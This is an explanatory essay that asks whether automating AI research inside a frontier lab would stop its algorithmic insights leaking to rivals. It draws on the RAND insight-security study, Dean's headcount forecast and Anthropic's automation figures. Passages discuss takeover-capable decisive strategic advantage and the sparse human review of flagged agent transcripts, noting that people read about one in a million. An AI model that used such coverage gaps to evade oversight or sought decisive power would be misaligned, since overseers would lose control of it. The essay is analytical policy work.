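# Would automating AI research inside one lab stop its discoveries from leaking?

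## What algorithmic insights are and how they leave a lab today

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete partly by developing techniques that their rivals lack. Over time, rivals learn some of these techniques. Researchers change jobs, compare notes with friends at other companies and publish papers, and spies and hackers steal what they can. Insight leakage occurs when a technique reaches a rival, by any route, without its developer's consent or intention. It helps keep the leading developers close in capability.

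Most of these routes depend on people, who may come to do much less of the work. Automated AI research means AI research in which AI systems propose the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and judge the results, with little or no human involvement. A research agent is an AI system that does such tasks on its own over many steps. Developers are already recruiting for this work. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), which draws on the news site The Information, Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, is rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later generations of AI. Some writers expect leakage largely to stop once AI systems do the research, because they do not resign or talk to recruiters. Testing that idea requires knowing what leaks now, and how.

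### Definition and examples

The three main inputs to AI development are computing power, data and algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The study groups these insights by the stage at which developers use them.

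An example from training is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Earlier designs processed text one word at a time. The transformer relates every word directly to the others through a mechanism called attention, so chips can process a whole passage in parallel. The standard example from refinement, the stage after training, is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Speculative decoding makes a finished model run faster. A small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model produce each word in turn. All three methods are now public, so they show what an algorithmic insight is but not what labs currently keep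 secret.

Insights like these can substitute for a lot of hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer that missed a year of progress would need almost three times as much computing power (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8) to make up for it.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. A thief who copies the weights gets one working model immediately, while a stolen algorithmic insight can't be run but can be applied to every model the thief builds afterwards. In RAND's example, a rival that learned how to do reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it publicly could have improved every language model it went on to train.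 A training recipe is of little direct use to a group without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though that group could still sell it to someone better equipped.

### What makes an insight easy to lose

A developer can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how easily an insight leaks.

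How easily an insight leaks depends most obviously on its size. One person can memorise a tuning trick that fits into a few sentences, whereas a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. It also depends on how many people have access. A small team can keep some secrets, but many techniques are useless until the engineers who run the training know them too, and each additional person could leak them.

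Where an insight is stored determines what kind of attack would work. Insights are kept in code, design documents, slides, chat logs and people's heads, usually in several of these at once. A hacker could copy a training recipe from the codebase, a thief could take the document that describes it, and someone could get the gist by talking to one of its developers. Some insights are also visible from outside the lab. A subtle training trick may leave no sign in the finished product, but anyone who used a reasoning model could see the general idea, which is that the model works through a problem at length before it answers.

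An insight's value to whoever gets it depends partly on its transferability and shelf life. A highly transferable technique works across many kinds of model, chip and task, so it attracts more thieves than a niche one. Shelf life is how long the insight gives its holder an edge, which can range from weeks to perhaps years. The edge can end because a better technique comes along or because a rival finds the same thing through its own research. The second case is called independent rediscovery, and it involves no leak.

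Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is the attention mechanism, which is valuable but compact enough that someone could learn it from an overheard phone call. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even when everyone is free to use it.

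### RAND's study and its ranking of threats

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their work in July 2026, but their main evidence comes from a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco. Twenty experts contributed, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time, and the team also held longer interviews with eight experts. Participants rated how feasible each method of attack would be for five classes of adversary, ranging from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to a state operation comparable to a thousand specialists with a budget of up to $1 billion.

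The catalogue lists 44 attack vectors, or distinct ways to obtain an insight. Thirty-eight come from an earlier RAND study of model weights. The six additions include using what former employees know, drawing out secrets in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The authors also set out five security levels to match the five classes of adversary. Each level is a set of protective measures.

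The experts ranked human routes first because so little information has to move for an insight to leak. Someone stealing model weights must get an enormous file past a network's defences, but a short chat or a glimpse of a whiteboard can be enough to leak an insight, and technical controls do not prevent that. AI researchers are also used to discussing their work openly and may not realise which details their employer regards as secret. The experts judged that even the weakest adversary could feasibly exploit the risk from former employees, because the weakness lies with the lab's own people and procedures and the attacker needs no particular skill.

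This ranking warrants some caution. Only one participant had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety; most came from security, and three specialised in espionage through human sources. They judged how feasible each route is, but nobody in the study counted actual leaks or measured how much rivals gained from them. The argument about small amounts of information seems sound regardless of who took part, but the study cannot show that conversation has harmed the labs more than, say, published papers have.

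### The ordinary routes

Outside the language of attack vectors, insights leave a lab in six familiar ways:

- Staff change jobs. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).
- People talk. The habit is much older than the AI industry: von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, explained that engineers often cannot find the know-how they need in print, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors.
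- Labs publish. This is usually deliberate, and so not leakage in the strict sense, although a paper can give away more than its authors meant to.
- Labs sell products. Outsiders can study a model's answers, speed and test scores and infer something of how its developer built it.
- Spies go after staff and premises. They can bribe, blackmail or seduce employees, place their own candidates in jobs, or bug a meeting room.
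- Intruders and disloyal insiders steal files. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a breach at OpenAI in 2023 that exposed internal details of its AI development.

Labs probably publish less of what they learn than they used to. In 2017, Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, partly because the best researchers wanted the reputation that came with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says public knowledge of how developers build their most advanced models is limited, and accepts that companies sometimes need to withhold details to protect trade secrets.

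Staff movement between labs shows no such decline. In August 2026, Axios described the leading labs as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem", with companies hiring from the same small pool of researchers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) estimates that the founders of Thinking Machines Lab had spent an average of three to four years at OpenAI, and those of Anthropic between two and four. Abiri points out that confidentiality agreements and trade secret law can restrict the disclosure of specific information, but leave researchers free to use the general methods and unwritten expertise they have picked up. Know-how can also leak before anyone is hired. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates.

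The broadest data on these moves come from *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used a database of about 535 million employment records to map how AI workers moved between firms from 2010 to 2022. Hiring grew more concentrated, with the top tenth of recipient firms taking 73.0% of incoming AI workers in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. But in the United States, an average of only 72.6% of the firms at the centre of the network kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other kinds of work. Know-how therefore has plenty of chances to move, and much of it probably flows towards a few large employers. However, the study measures the movement of people, not ideas, and its firms include banks and retailers as well as AI developers.

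It is uncertain how long AI insights take to reach rivals. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that rivals generally learned of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. If AI insights leaked at the same pace, and a leader's private progress matched the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the leader would hold an edge equivalent to having roughly three times its rivals' computing power. Mansfield's figures are old and come from other industries, and AI insights may well leak faster because researchers change employers so often.

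### Why leakage narrows leads

Leaks let a follower skip part of the research, which limits the leader's lead without eliminating it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader finds 20 insights a year and a follower finds ten of the same 20 unaided. Without leaks, the gap grows by ten insights a year, reaching 50 after five years. If every insight leaks one year after its discovery, the follower is never missing more than the 20 from the past year, however long the race goes on.

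That ceiling bears on what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes a definition under which an actor has this advantage when its superiority, in technology and otherwise, is great enough for "complete world domination". In the 2017 paper, Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them then stay near the front, and any single AI system is less likely to get far enough ahead to dominate. The paper is about deliberate openness, but a leaked idea equalises developers in the same way.

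Many people have concluded that no project will ever get that far ahead, a view that AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes. As it paraphrases their argument, trade and technology theft will spread progress among many projects, and coalitions will offset whatever advantage the front-runner has.

Recent history gives this view some support. Abiri notes that on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. But Abiri credits several causes, including cheaper computation, openly released models, breaches and staff turnover, so we can't tell from these figures how much leakage contributed. Chinese developers also closed some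 of the gap with their own inventions.

Bostrom warned that a developer with a narrow lead could not pause for safety work without losing the lead to someone less careful, but he also granted that close competition makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

A leader could also become dominant even if its ideas spread. *Decisive Economic Advantage* simulates a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions, and counts a run as decisive if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's and the gap is still widening. Between 40% and 60% of the runs were decisive. In 96% of those, better AI was speeding up further AI progress, and leakage would erode that kind of lead. In the other 82 decisive runs, the leader won through accumulation alone, mostly by reinvesting its AI income in computing infrastructure faster than the follower could respond.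 This can continue even when the technology spreads fairly freely.

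## The argument that automated research would keep discoveries inside

If leaks help keep the leading developers close together, a lab whose discoveries stopped leaking could pull further ahead every year. Automating research might stop the leaks, and labs are already working towards it. OpenAI reported in 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

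### The premises

Different writers have supplied different parts of the argument. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Most insight leakage today runs through researchers, who change jobs, talk to friends at other labs and sometimes sell what they know.
2. Research agents have no career, no friends at rival labs and no wish for credit, so they lack the usual reasons to leak.
3. A lab can make thousands of copies of an agent, give each copy only the information its task requires, and shut it down when the task ends.
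4. Because agents do the detailed work, far fewer people need to know any given insight.
5. Agents make discoveries much faster than human researchers did, while the remaining people leak no faster than before.

If all five are true, rivals receive a shrinking share of a growing body of discoveries.

The argument is that agents would have no reason to leak and that discovery would speed up while leaking would not. Fewer people or agents would also hold each insight, because each copy can work with little information and few people need to know the results. How much these points matter depends on whether researchers are the main leak. If rivals learned mostly from products or stolen files, replacing researchers would change little. The evidence that researchers are the main leak is reasonable but indirect, because it rests on the RAND experts' judgements and not on a count of leaks.

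The motive premise is plausible, but it doesn't show that research agents would keep secrets reliably. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser who works with newly rich technology workers, told Axios that they want to secure their finances while they can, and that even very successful engineers often ask what would happen if their luck changed. A recruiter can exploit that worry in a person but not in a research agent. The premise also applies to some deliberate publication, since a lab that recruits few researchers has less need to let them build a reputation through papers. But an agent with no reason to leak could still disclose something by mistake, or because someone tricked it.

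Giving each copy only the information its work requires is a form of compartmentalization. This makes human organisations less productive, because people who can't compare notes repeat each other's work and miss connections. A lab using agents could reduce this loss by starting a fresh copy with exactly the right documents, but it would have to know in advance which documents those are, and in research that is often unclear.

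### Whether one project's discoveries stay local

The idea that one project could keep its discoveries to itself is older than today's leading labs. In the 2000s the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long dispute about the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Yudkowsky expected a single project to go through it alone, while Hanson expected discoveries to spread, so that many projects would advance together.

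In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks why the most advanced country does not pull further and further ahead, as it should if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to produce. His explanation is that knowledge spreads between countries. He argued that China's economy was growing by about 8% a year, compared with about 3% for Australia's, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. By contrast, useful mutations in early humans did not pass to chimpanzees, which fell further behind.

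How far the leading project gets ahead therefore depends partly on how easily improvements spread between projects. Yudkowsky described an extreme case in which they hardly spread at all. There are few leading projects, they publish little, and the one that finds the crucial algorithmic improvement keeps it. Their systems also differ too much in design for them to share improvements easily. If the leader's progress then accelerates sharply enough, a seven-day lead can become impossible to close. At the other extreme, AI systems are similar enough for projects to trade improvements freely. Few innovations stay secret, because an inventor gains more by selling an innovation to many buyers than by using it alone.

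Secrecy and incompatibility each protect the leader in the first case. Incompatibility probably offers little protection, because today's language models share the transformer design and a good training technique often works on many of them. An automated lab would therefore have to rely on secrecy.

Yudkowsky had already accepted that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and he respected Hanson's argument that designs might become more alike. He still leaned towards the local case, mainly because he expected very large returns from AI that improves AI. With large enough returns, a project can exploit a discovery before anyone has time to copy it, even if the discovery leaks.

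In *Two draft papers*, a 2006 message to a mailing list, Hanson objected that although ideas move far more easily within one person's head than between people, most innovation still comes from ideas that people share, because any one person innovates so slowly compared with the whole economy. An isolated AI system would therefore need an enormous advantage in internal communication to outpace everyone else.

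A lab that automated its research might lose less by cutting itself off from the rest of the field. In *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article from the AI news site Transformer, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research suggests that the top human researchers behind today's biggest innovations might number only in the "double digits". He imagines a lab running thousands or millions of AI copies at that level. Such a lab could contain more research effort than the entire field does today.

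However, Hanson's point counts against compartmentalization. A million agents outperform the outside world only if they can build on one another's results, so a lab that tells each copy as little as possible gives up part of that advantage. The lab might compromise by letting a few closely guarded agents see everything while the rest see fragments. It is unclear how much this would slow research, and the answer affects both the headcount and speed premises.

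Hanson also argued from history that innovators have usually gained a significant but not decisive advantage, because others copied or complemented their work fairly quickly (Open Philanthropy 2016, notes of a conversation with him). During the Industrial Revolution, Europeans needed to trade with the rest of the world, and their innovations spread as they traded. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson described powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for a long time as "quite rare". This record is a reason to doubt that secrecy will be easy. But past projects depended on human workers, so they can't show what happens when most of those workers are gone. They are better evidence about trade, since a lab that needs revenue has to sell something whether people or AIs do its research.

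### Hoarding inside one company

In the 2019 post for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo used a simple model to show why one project might come to dominate without out-innovating the rest of the world combined. He was answering people who thought this was impossible. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard each one. It can use everything public plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total.

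Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world publishes 100 discoveries a year, the leader hoards 12 of its own and the runner-up hoards ten. After five years the leader can use 560 discoveries and the runner-up 550. The leader made only a small fraction of its 560, but its lead over the runner-up grows by two a year. Kokotajlo added that a fuller model would let each innovation speed up the search for the next, which would widen the gap faster.

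All this depends on hoards of innovations staying private. Kokotajlo named three ways they might get out: leaks, spies, and selling or using an innovation in a way that makes it easy to copy. He adopted a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. But he argued that leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more frequent, because human nature and the kinds of institution people work in would stay the same. As a precedent, he cited the Soviet Union, which took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

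In the earlier example, the leader finds 20 insights a year and each one leaks after a year, so the follower is never missing more than 20. If discovery speeds up tenfold and the delay stays at a year, the follower can be missing up to 200. The maximum returns to 20 if the delay also shrinks to a tenth of a year.

Leaks through job changes probably wouldn't speed up along with research, since people take time to leave one employer and settle in at another, however fast their lab is working. Leaks through theft might, because an intruder with continuing access to a lab's files can take new results as they are added. Kokotajlo was not especially confident himself, and thought that new AI technologies could make leaking and spying either easier or harder.

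The size of the speed-up is uncertain too. Transformer cites interviews with AI researchers that suggest AI progress could become two to 20 times faster. With a twofold speed-up, the follower's maximum deficit rises only from 20 insights to 40. Davidson thinks the speed-up could be much larger, but he regards limited computing power as the strongest objection to his view. Agents may propose ideas much faster than the available chips can test them.

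Kokotajlo also argued that a company can hoard ideas for a few years more easily than an industrial economy can. As he remembered the history, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. "Entire economies are a lot more leaky than AI projects," he wrote. The comparison seems right in one respect, since a lab can confine a training method to a small team, while a country gets little from a technology unless many firms use it. But AI labs constantly hire from one another, so a single company may leak much more than the comparison suggests.

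On these grounds Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more, if Christiano's forecast was correct. He thought a lead equal to about 30 years of industrial-era progress would probably be enough. In his scenario the leading companies "go quiet", and leaks, spying and sales cut the front-runner's lead from a year to six months. The post equates six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but a speedup of 10 to 100 times gives only five to 50 years. For a six-month lead to equal 30 years, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo later concluded that the original argument contained a big mistake.

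### Replacing the people who know

Kokotajlo assumed that human researchers would still work at the labs and would keep leaking discoveries at about the current rate. Two works from 2025 go further and describe labs that exclude most people from the research.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about how AI might overtake human researchers, Dean (2025) wrote that research automation "allows frontier companies to heavily silo their staff". Dean thought that employees at leading labs could probably reproduce important secrets from memory, which helps both spies and rivals who recruit those employees. Once AI agents do most of the research, the lab no longer needs to share it with most of its employees. Dean forecast that the number with access to the latest secrets would fall from about 2,000 to about 100 by the end of 2027.

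Dean did not expect automation to be sufficient, and his measure of security helps explain why. He ranked a lab's ideas from the past month by usefulness, took the top ten kilobytes, and asked whether the lab could stop an attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of them. A thief would have to move about two terabytes to steal the model weights, but one kilobyte is roughly a long paragraph, which a single well-informed person could memorise. The forecast therefore also relies on government help, relocating researchers, disconnecting machines from outside networks, and AI surveillance. Even with these measures, the leading American lab in the forecast cannot protect its secrets from the most capable states until 2028.

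*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a 2025 essay, explains more fully why AI workers might be easier to control. Its author sums up the idea as "Three can keep a secret if two are AIs". The author asks readers to imagine a researcher on a secret military project in North Korea who can't leave the site for years, takes frequent lie-detector tests, and suspects that the news from other parts of the project is false. The project's security staff monitor every conversation. The author thinks many autocracies would use such methods if they were affordable and did not slow the work down.

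Strict secrecy measures might be both cheap and practical with AI workers. Nobody grants the systems rights, and their owners can monitor everything they do, interrogate them more invasively than they could a person, and erase their memories. In the author's scenario, a very small team of research scientists directs thousands of AI workers. Junior staff move to unrelated teams to avoid a sudden exodus that would arouse suspicion. AI assistants give the remaining employees restricted information only when a task requires it, so those employees know little about the lab's overall progress.

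The essay argues for this picture but does not test it. One of its reviewers doubted that a company would reorganise itself so drastically, given its inertia and the wishes of its staff. This points to a gap in the headcount premise, because automation lets a lab restrict knowledge to fewer people, but managers still have to decide to do it. Partly automated research also still needs informed people. OpenAI's automated intern works on well-defined tasks under human direction, so someone has to understand the research well enough to define them.

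The author was also asking about a different secret, namely whether a company could hide that an intelligence explosion was under way. Some of the obstacles in the essay matter less for hiding algorithmic insights. For example, huge data centres are visible from space, but a satellite photograph can show only that a lab is expanding, not how it trains its models.

The need for money could limit secrecy of either kind. The author suggests that companies build in public today partly because their founders like to, but also because successful products attract recruits and investors want to see users and revenue. Automation would make recruits less important, but companies would still need money for chips. The author uses a working estimate of $10 billion to $100 billion for the cost of an intelligence explosion, and suggests that a company could raise some of that by selling weaker models while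 keeping its best ones private. Davidson likewise thinks that private models might become the norm once they drive most research.

### Three conclusions

The premises can seem to support three conclusions, each harder to establish than the one before: that less leaks through researchers, that less leaks in total, and that the leader's advantage lasts.

Leakage through researchers will fall only if labs restrict access and the people who still have access don't become much more likely to leak. Suppose each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a particular insight within a year. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 100 people, it is about 10%. But if spies and recruiters then concentrate on those 100 and the risk per person rises to 1%, the chance returns to about 63%.

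Total leakage falls only if leaks through other routes grow by less than leaks through researchers shrink. Suppose a lab finds 20 insights a year and loses 12 of them, nine through researchers and three through products, theft and other routes. After automation it finds 200 a year and loses only four through researchers, but the other routes still leak 15% of what it finds, or 30, so total leakage rises to 34. Such growth is plausible for theft, since an intruder who copies a document store takes whatever it contains.

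| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Insights found per year | 20 | 200 |
| Lost through researchers | 9 | 4 |
| Lost by other routes | 3 | 30 |
| Total lost | 12 | 34 |
| Share lost | 60% | 17% |
| Kept inside | 8 | 166 |

In this invented case, rivals receive almost three times as many insights as before, while the leader keeps about 20 times as many to itself. Leakage has therefore risen if measured by the number of insights that escape, but fallen if measured by the share that do.

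Even a large private stock of insights may not give the leader a lasting advantage. A lead can be measured in ideas, as the number of insights the leader has that a rival lacks, or in time, as how long the rival needs to reach the leader's present position. In the hoarding example, the leader was ten discoveries ahead after five years, but the runner-up was gaining 110 a year, so it would match the leader's current total in about 33 days.

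For the advantage to last, the private insights must also stay useful and matter more than anything a rival has more of, such as computing power. The leader must be able to fund its research without selling products that reveal too much. Most importantly, rivals must not find the same insights themselves. If the leader finds 200 a year and a rival with its own agents independently finds 190 of them, the leader gains only ten a year on that rival, even if nothing leaks.

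## The people who would still know: overseers, managers and departing staff

If agents take over the research, a lab could in principle keep its discoveries from almost everyone. In late 2026, agents at the leading labs write most of the code and run many of the experiments, but people still choose research directions, approve expensive training runs and decide what to release. Those people need to know a good deal about what works, and a spy or a rival can try to recruit, trick or hire any of them.

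### How far automation has gone

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its AI research its own model, Claude, performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of this in September 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a study by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains the scale behind the index, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close human direction, and people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At the next level, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve.

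In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, and it worked fully autonomously on none of the parts that Anthropic measured. So in at least 64% of the work, people were still directing agents closely. They will usually understand what the agents found, so most discoveries at Anthropic are probably still known to at least one person.

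The index is a rough guide. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude then investigated how staff and agents had done them, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Claude was in effect grading its own contribution. A share of tasks also doesn't show who came up with the most important insights.

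METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined that second question between August and October 2026, spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other labs.

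METR also concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic's researchers, however, described early signs that this could soon change. For now, automation seems to have gone furthest in work that a computer can check. People still take part in the most important steps, so they probably know the insights that rivals would most like to have.

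This may not last long. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had passed an earlier warning threshold.

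### What people still do

Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between executing research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Labs have handed nearly all of the execution to AI agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and by November OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

Review is largely automated too. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and staff read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues infer a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore read at most one in a million, which is too few for anyone to learn the lab's discoveries from reviewing transcripts.

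But these figures cover only safety monitoring, and researchers also read results in their ordinary work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues cite the company's remark that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Staff evidently still read a lot of what the agents produce. The waiting also gives labs a commercial reason to take people out of the process, whatever they think about secrecy.

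Decision-making is the part of AI research that has been automated least. People still set the broad directions, and chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees still give final approval for consequential steps such as deploying a model. Anyone approving an expensive training run presumably wants to know what is new in it and what the smaller experiments showed. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction. Whoever set it still knew what the project was trying to find out and could have asked how it went.

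Oversight also brings in outsiders. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports giving evaluators employee-like access. Pistillo and colleagues want independent or government assessors to examine how much each company has delegated to its agents. These arrangements may make AI development safer, but they also increase the number of people who may learn a lab's secrets.

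A lab can limit leaks through outside evaluators by redacting what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The evaluators had already seen the redacted information, so Anthropic still depends on them not to disclose it.

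### From 2,000 people to 100

A lab could respond by restricting access to a small group. Dean's April 2025 forecast, written for the AI 2027 scenario, is the most specific estimate of that group's size. It defines access as being authorised by the lab to see more than a tenth (about a page of text) of the 20 most useful kilobytes of secrets from the past 30 days.

Dean expected the number of such people to fall from 2,000 to 100, reaching 200 during 2027, as the lab fired some employees and cut others off from information. Dean also estimated that the share who were compromised, meaning that they were actively passing secrets to the opposing side as spies or under coercion, would begin at about 0.5% and peak at 1% in 2026. In the forecast, China keeps one source among the 200 until August 2027, when that person loses access as the group shrinks again.

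Research has sped up at least as quickly as the scenario assumed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the twofold speed-up that METR found several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. The headcount forecast is harder to check. Dean expected no fall before 2027, so a lab with 2,000 well-informed employees today would match that forecast. Anthropic's published measurements cover AI's share of the research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power, but not the number of people with access.

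The cut may also come later than the automation that makes it possible. In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading lab's best model in early 2027, and the theft helps bring the US government into the lab's security. Without such a shock, a real lab would have to accept slower collaboration and unhappy staff to guard against a loss it hasn't yet noticed.

### The chance that nobody is compromised

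Suppose that each of *n* people has the same probability *p* of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that none of them is compromised is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. With Dean's figures, this gives:

| People with access | Chance that nobody is compromised, at 0.5% each | Chance that nobody is compromised, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 200 | 37% | 13% |
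| 100 | 61% | 37% |

At 2,000 people, someone in the lab is almost certainly passing on secrets. Cutting the number to 100 helps a lot, but still leaves a 39% to 63% chance of at least one spy or coerced employee. For a 90% chance of having none, the lab would need to cut the group to about 21 people at the 0.5% rate, or ten at the 1% rate, and ten people would struggle to direct 30,000 agents.

The result depends just as much on the rate. For 100 people, the chance of having no spy falls to 13% if the rate doubles to 2%, and rises to 90% if better vetting cuts the rate to 0.1%.

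A small group helps most with vetting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a lab trying to resist the most capable states would need measures including isolated facilities, government-standard background checks, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect such measures to reshape how an organisation works. Imposing them on 100 people is far easier than on 2,000. But people who could get another job within a week may prefer to leave, and the lab would then lose staff who only might have been spies.

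The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because spies recruit their friends and relatives. If spies are clustered in this way, then at the same average rate of compromise a lab is more likely to have no spies, but a lab with one spy is more likely to have several.

These calculations don't cover people without authorised access, although Dean thought in 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain important insights. They also leave out staff who take jobs at other labs, because those people are neither spies nor victims of coercion.

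### What the Manhattan Project lost

Dean based the 0.5% rate on the Manhattan Project, roughly estimating that about five of its 1,000 most important employees were spies. The American government guarded the project far more closely than any AI lab guards its research today. At Los Alamos, the isolated New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, the army censored mail and restricted travel.

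The project's central design still leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, separately passed on information about the same weapon, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied sketches of components. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. It exploded in August 1949, and Fuchs did not confess until January 1950.

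Fuchs and Hall both offered their help out of political conviction, so paying the remaining staff extremely well would address only one motive for spying. The late confession also makes the base rate uncertain, because any count of spies includes only those who were eventually identified. On the other hand, the Soviet Union was an American ally during the war, which probably made it easier for sympathisers to justify spying.

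The comparison may make leaks look less damaging than they would be in AI. Kokotajlo took comfort from the fact that the Soviet bomb came four years after the American one, but the Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce plutonium before it could use what its spies had sent. A leading AI developer already has its data centres, so it can begin testing a better training method within days of learning about it. The delay depends mostly on how much engineering the method needs.

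The Manhattan Project also had no commercial rivals that Fuchs could have left to join. AI researchers can resign and move to a better-funded competitor, so a rate of compromise based on wartime spies covers only a small part of the risk from people.

### Planted candidates and friendly questions

Spies have several ways to reach the remaining staff, and automation affects each differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe candidate placement, in which an adversary trains agents to be strong applicants for sensitive jobs. They consider it costly but highly effective. A lab that hires few researchers gives these agents few chances to get in. But a state may have trained agents long before it chose a target, and some may already work at the leading labs. By the time the lab picks its inner group of 100, a planted employee with several years of good work might be an obvious choice.

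Elicitation takes far fewer resources. Someone starts a seemingly innocent conversation and asks questions that lead the other person to reveal technical details without noticing. It can happen at a conference dinner, in a technical forum or in a group chat. Automation should reduce this kind of leak among ordinary staff, who would have fewer fresh details to let slip. It would help less with senior managers, who would know more than almost anyone else at the lab and would still have to talk to investors, officials, customers and recruits.

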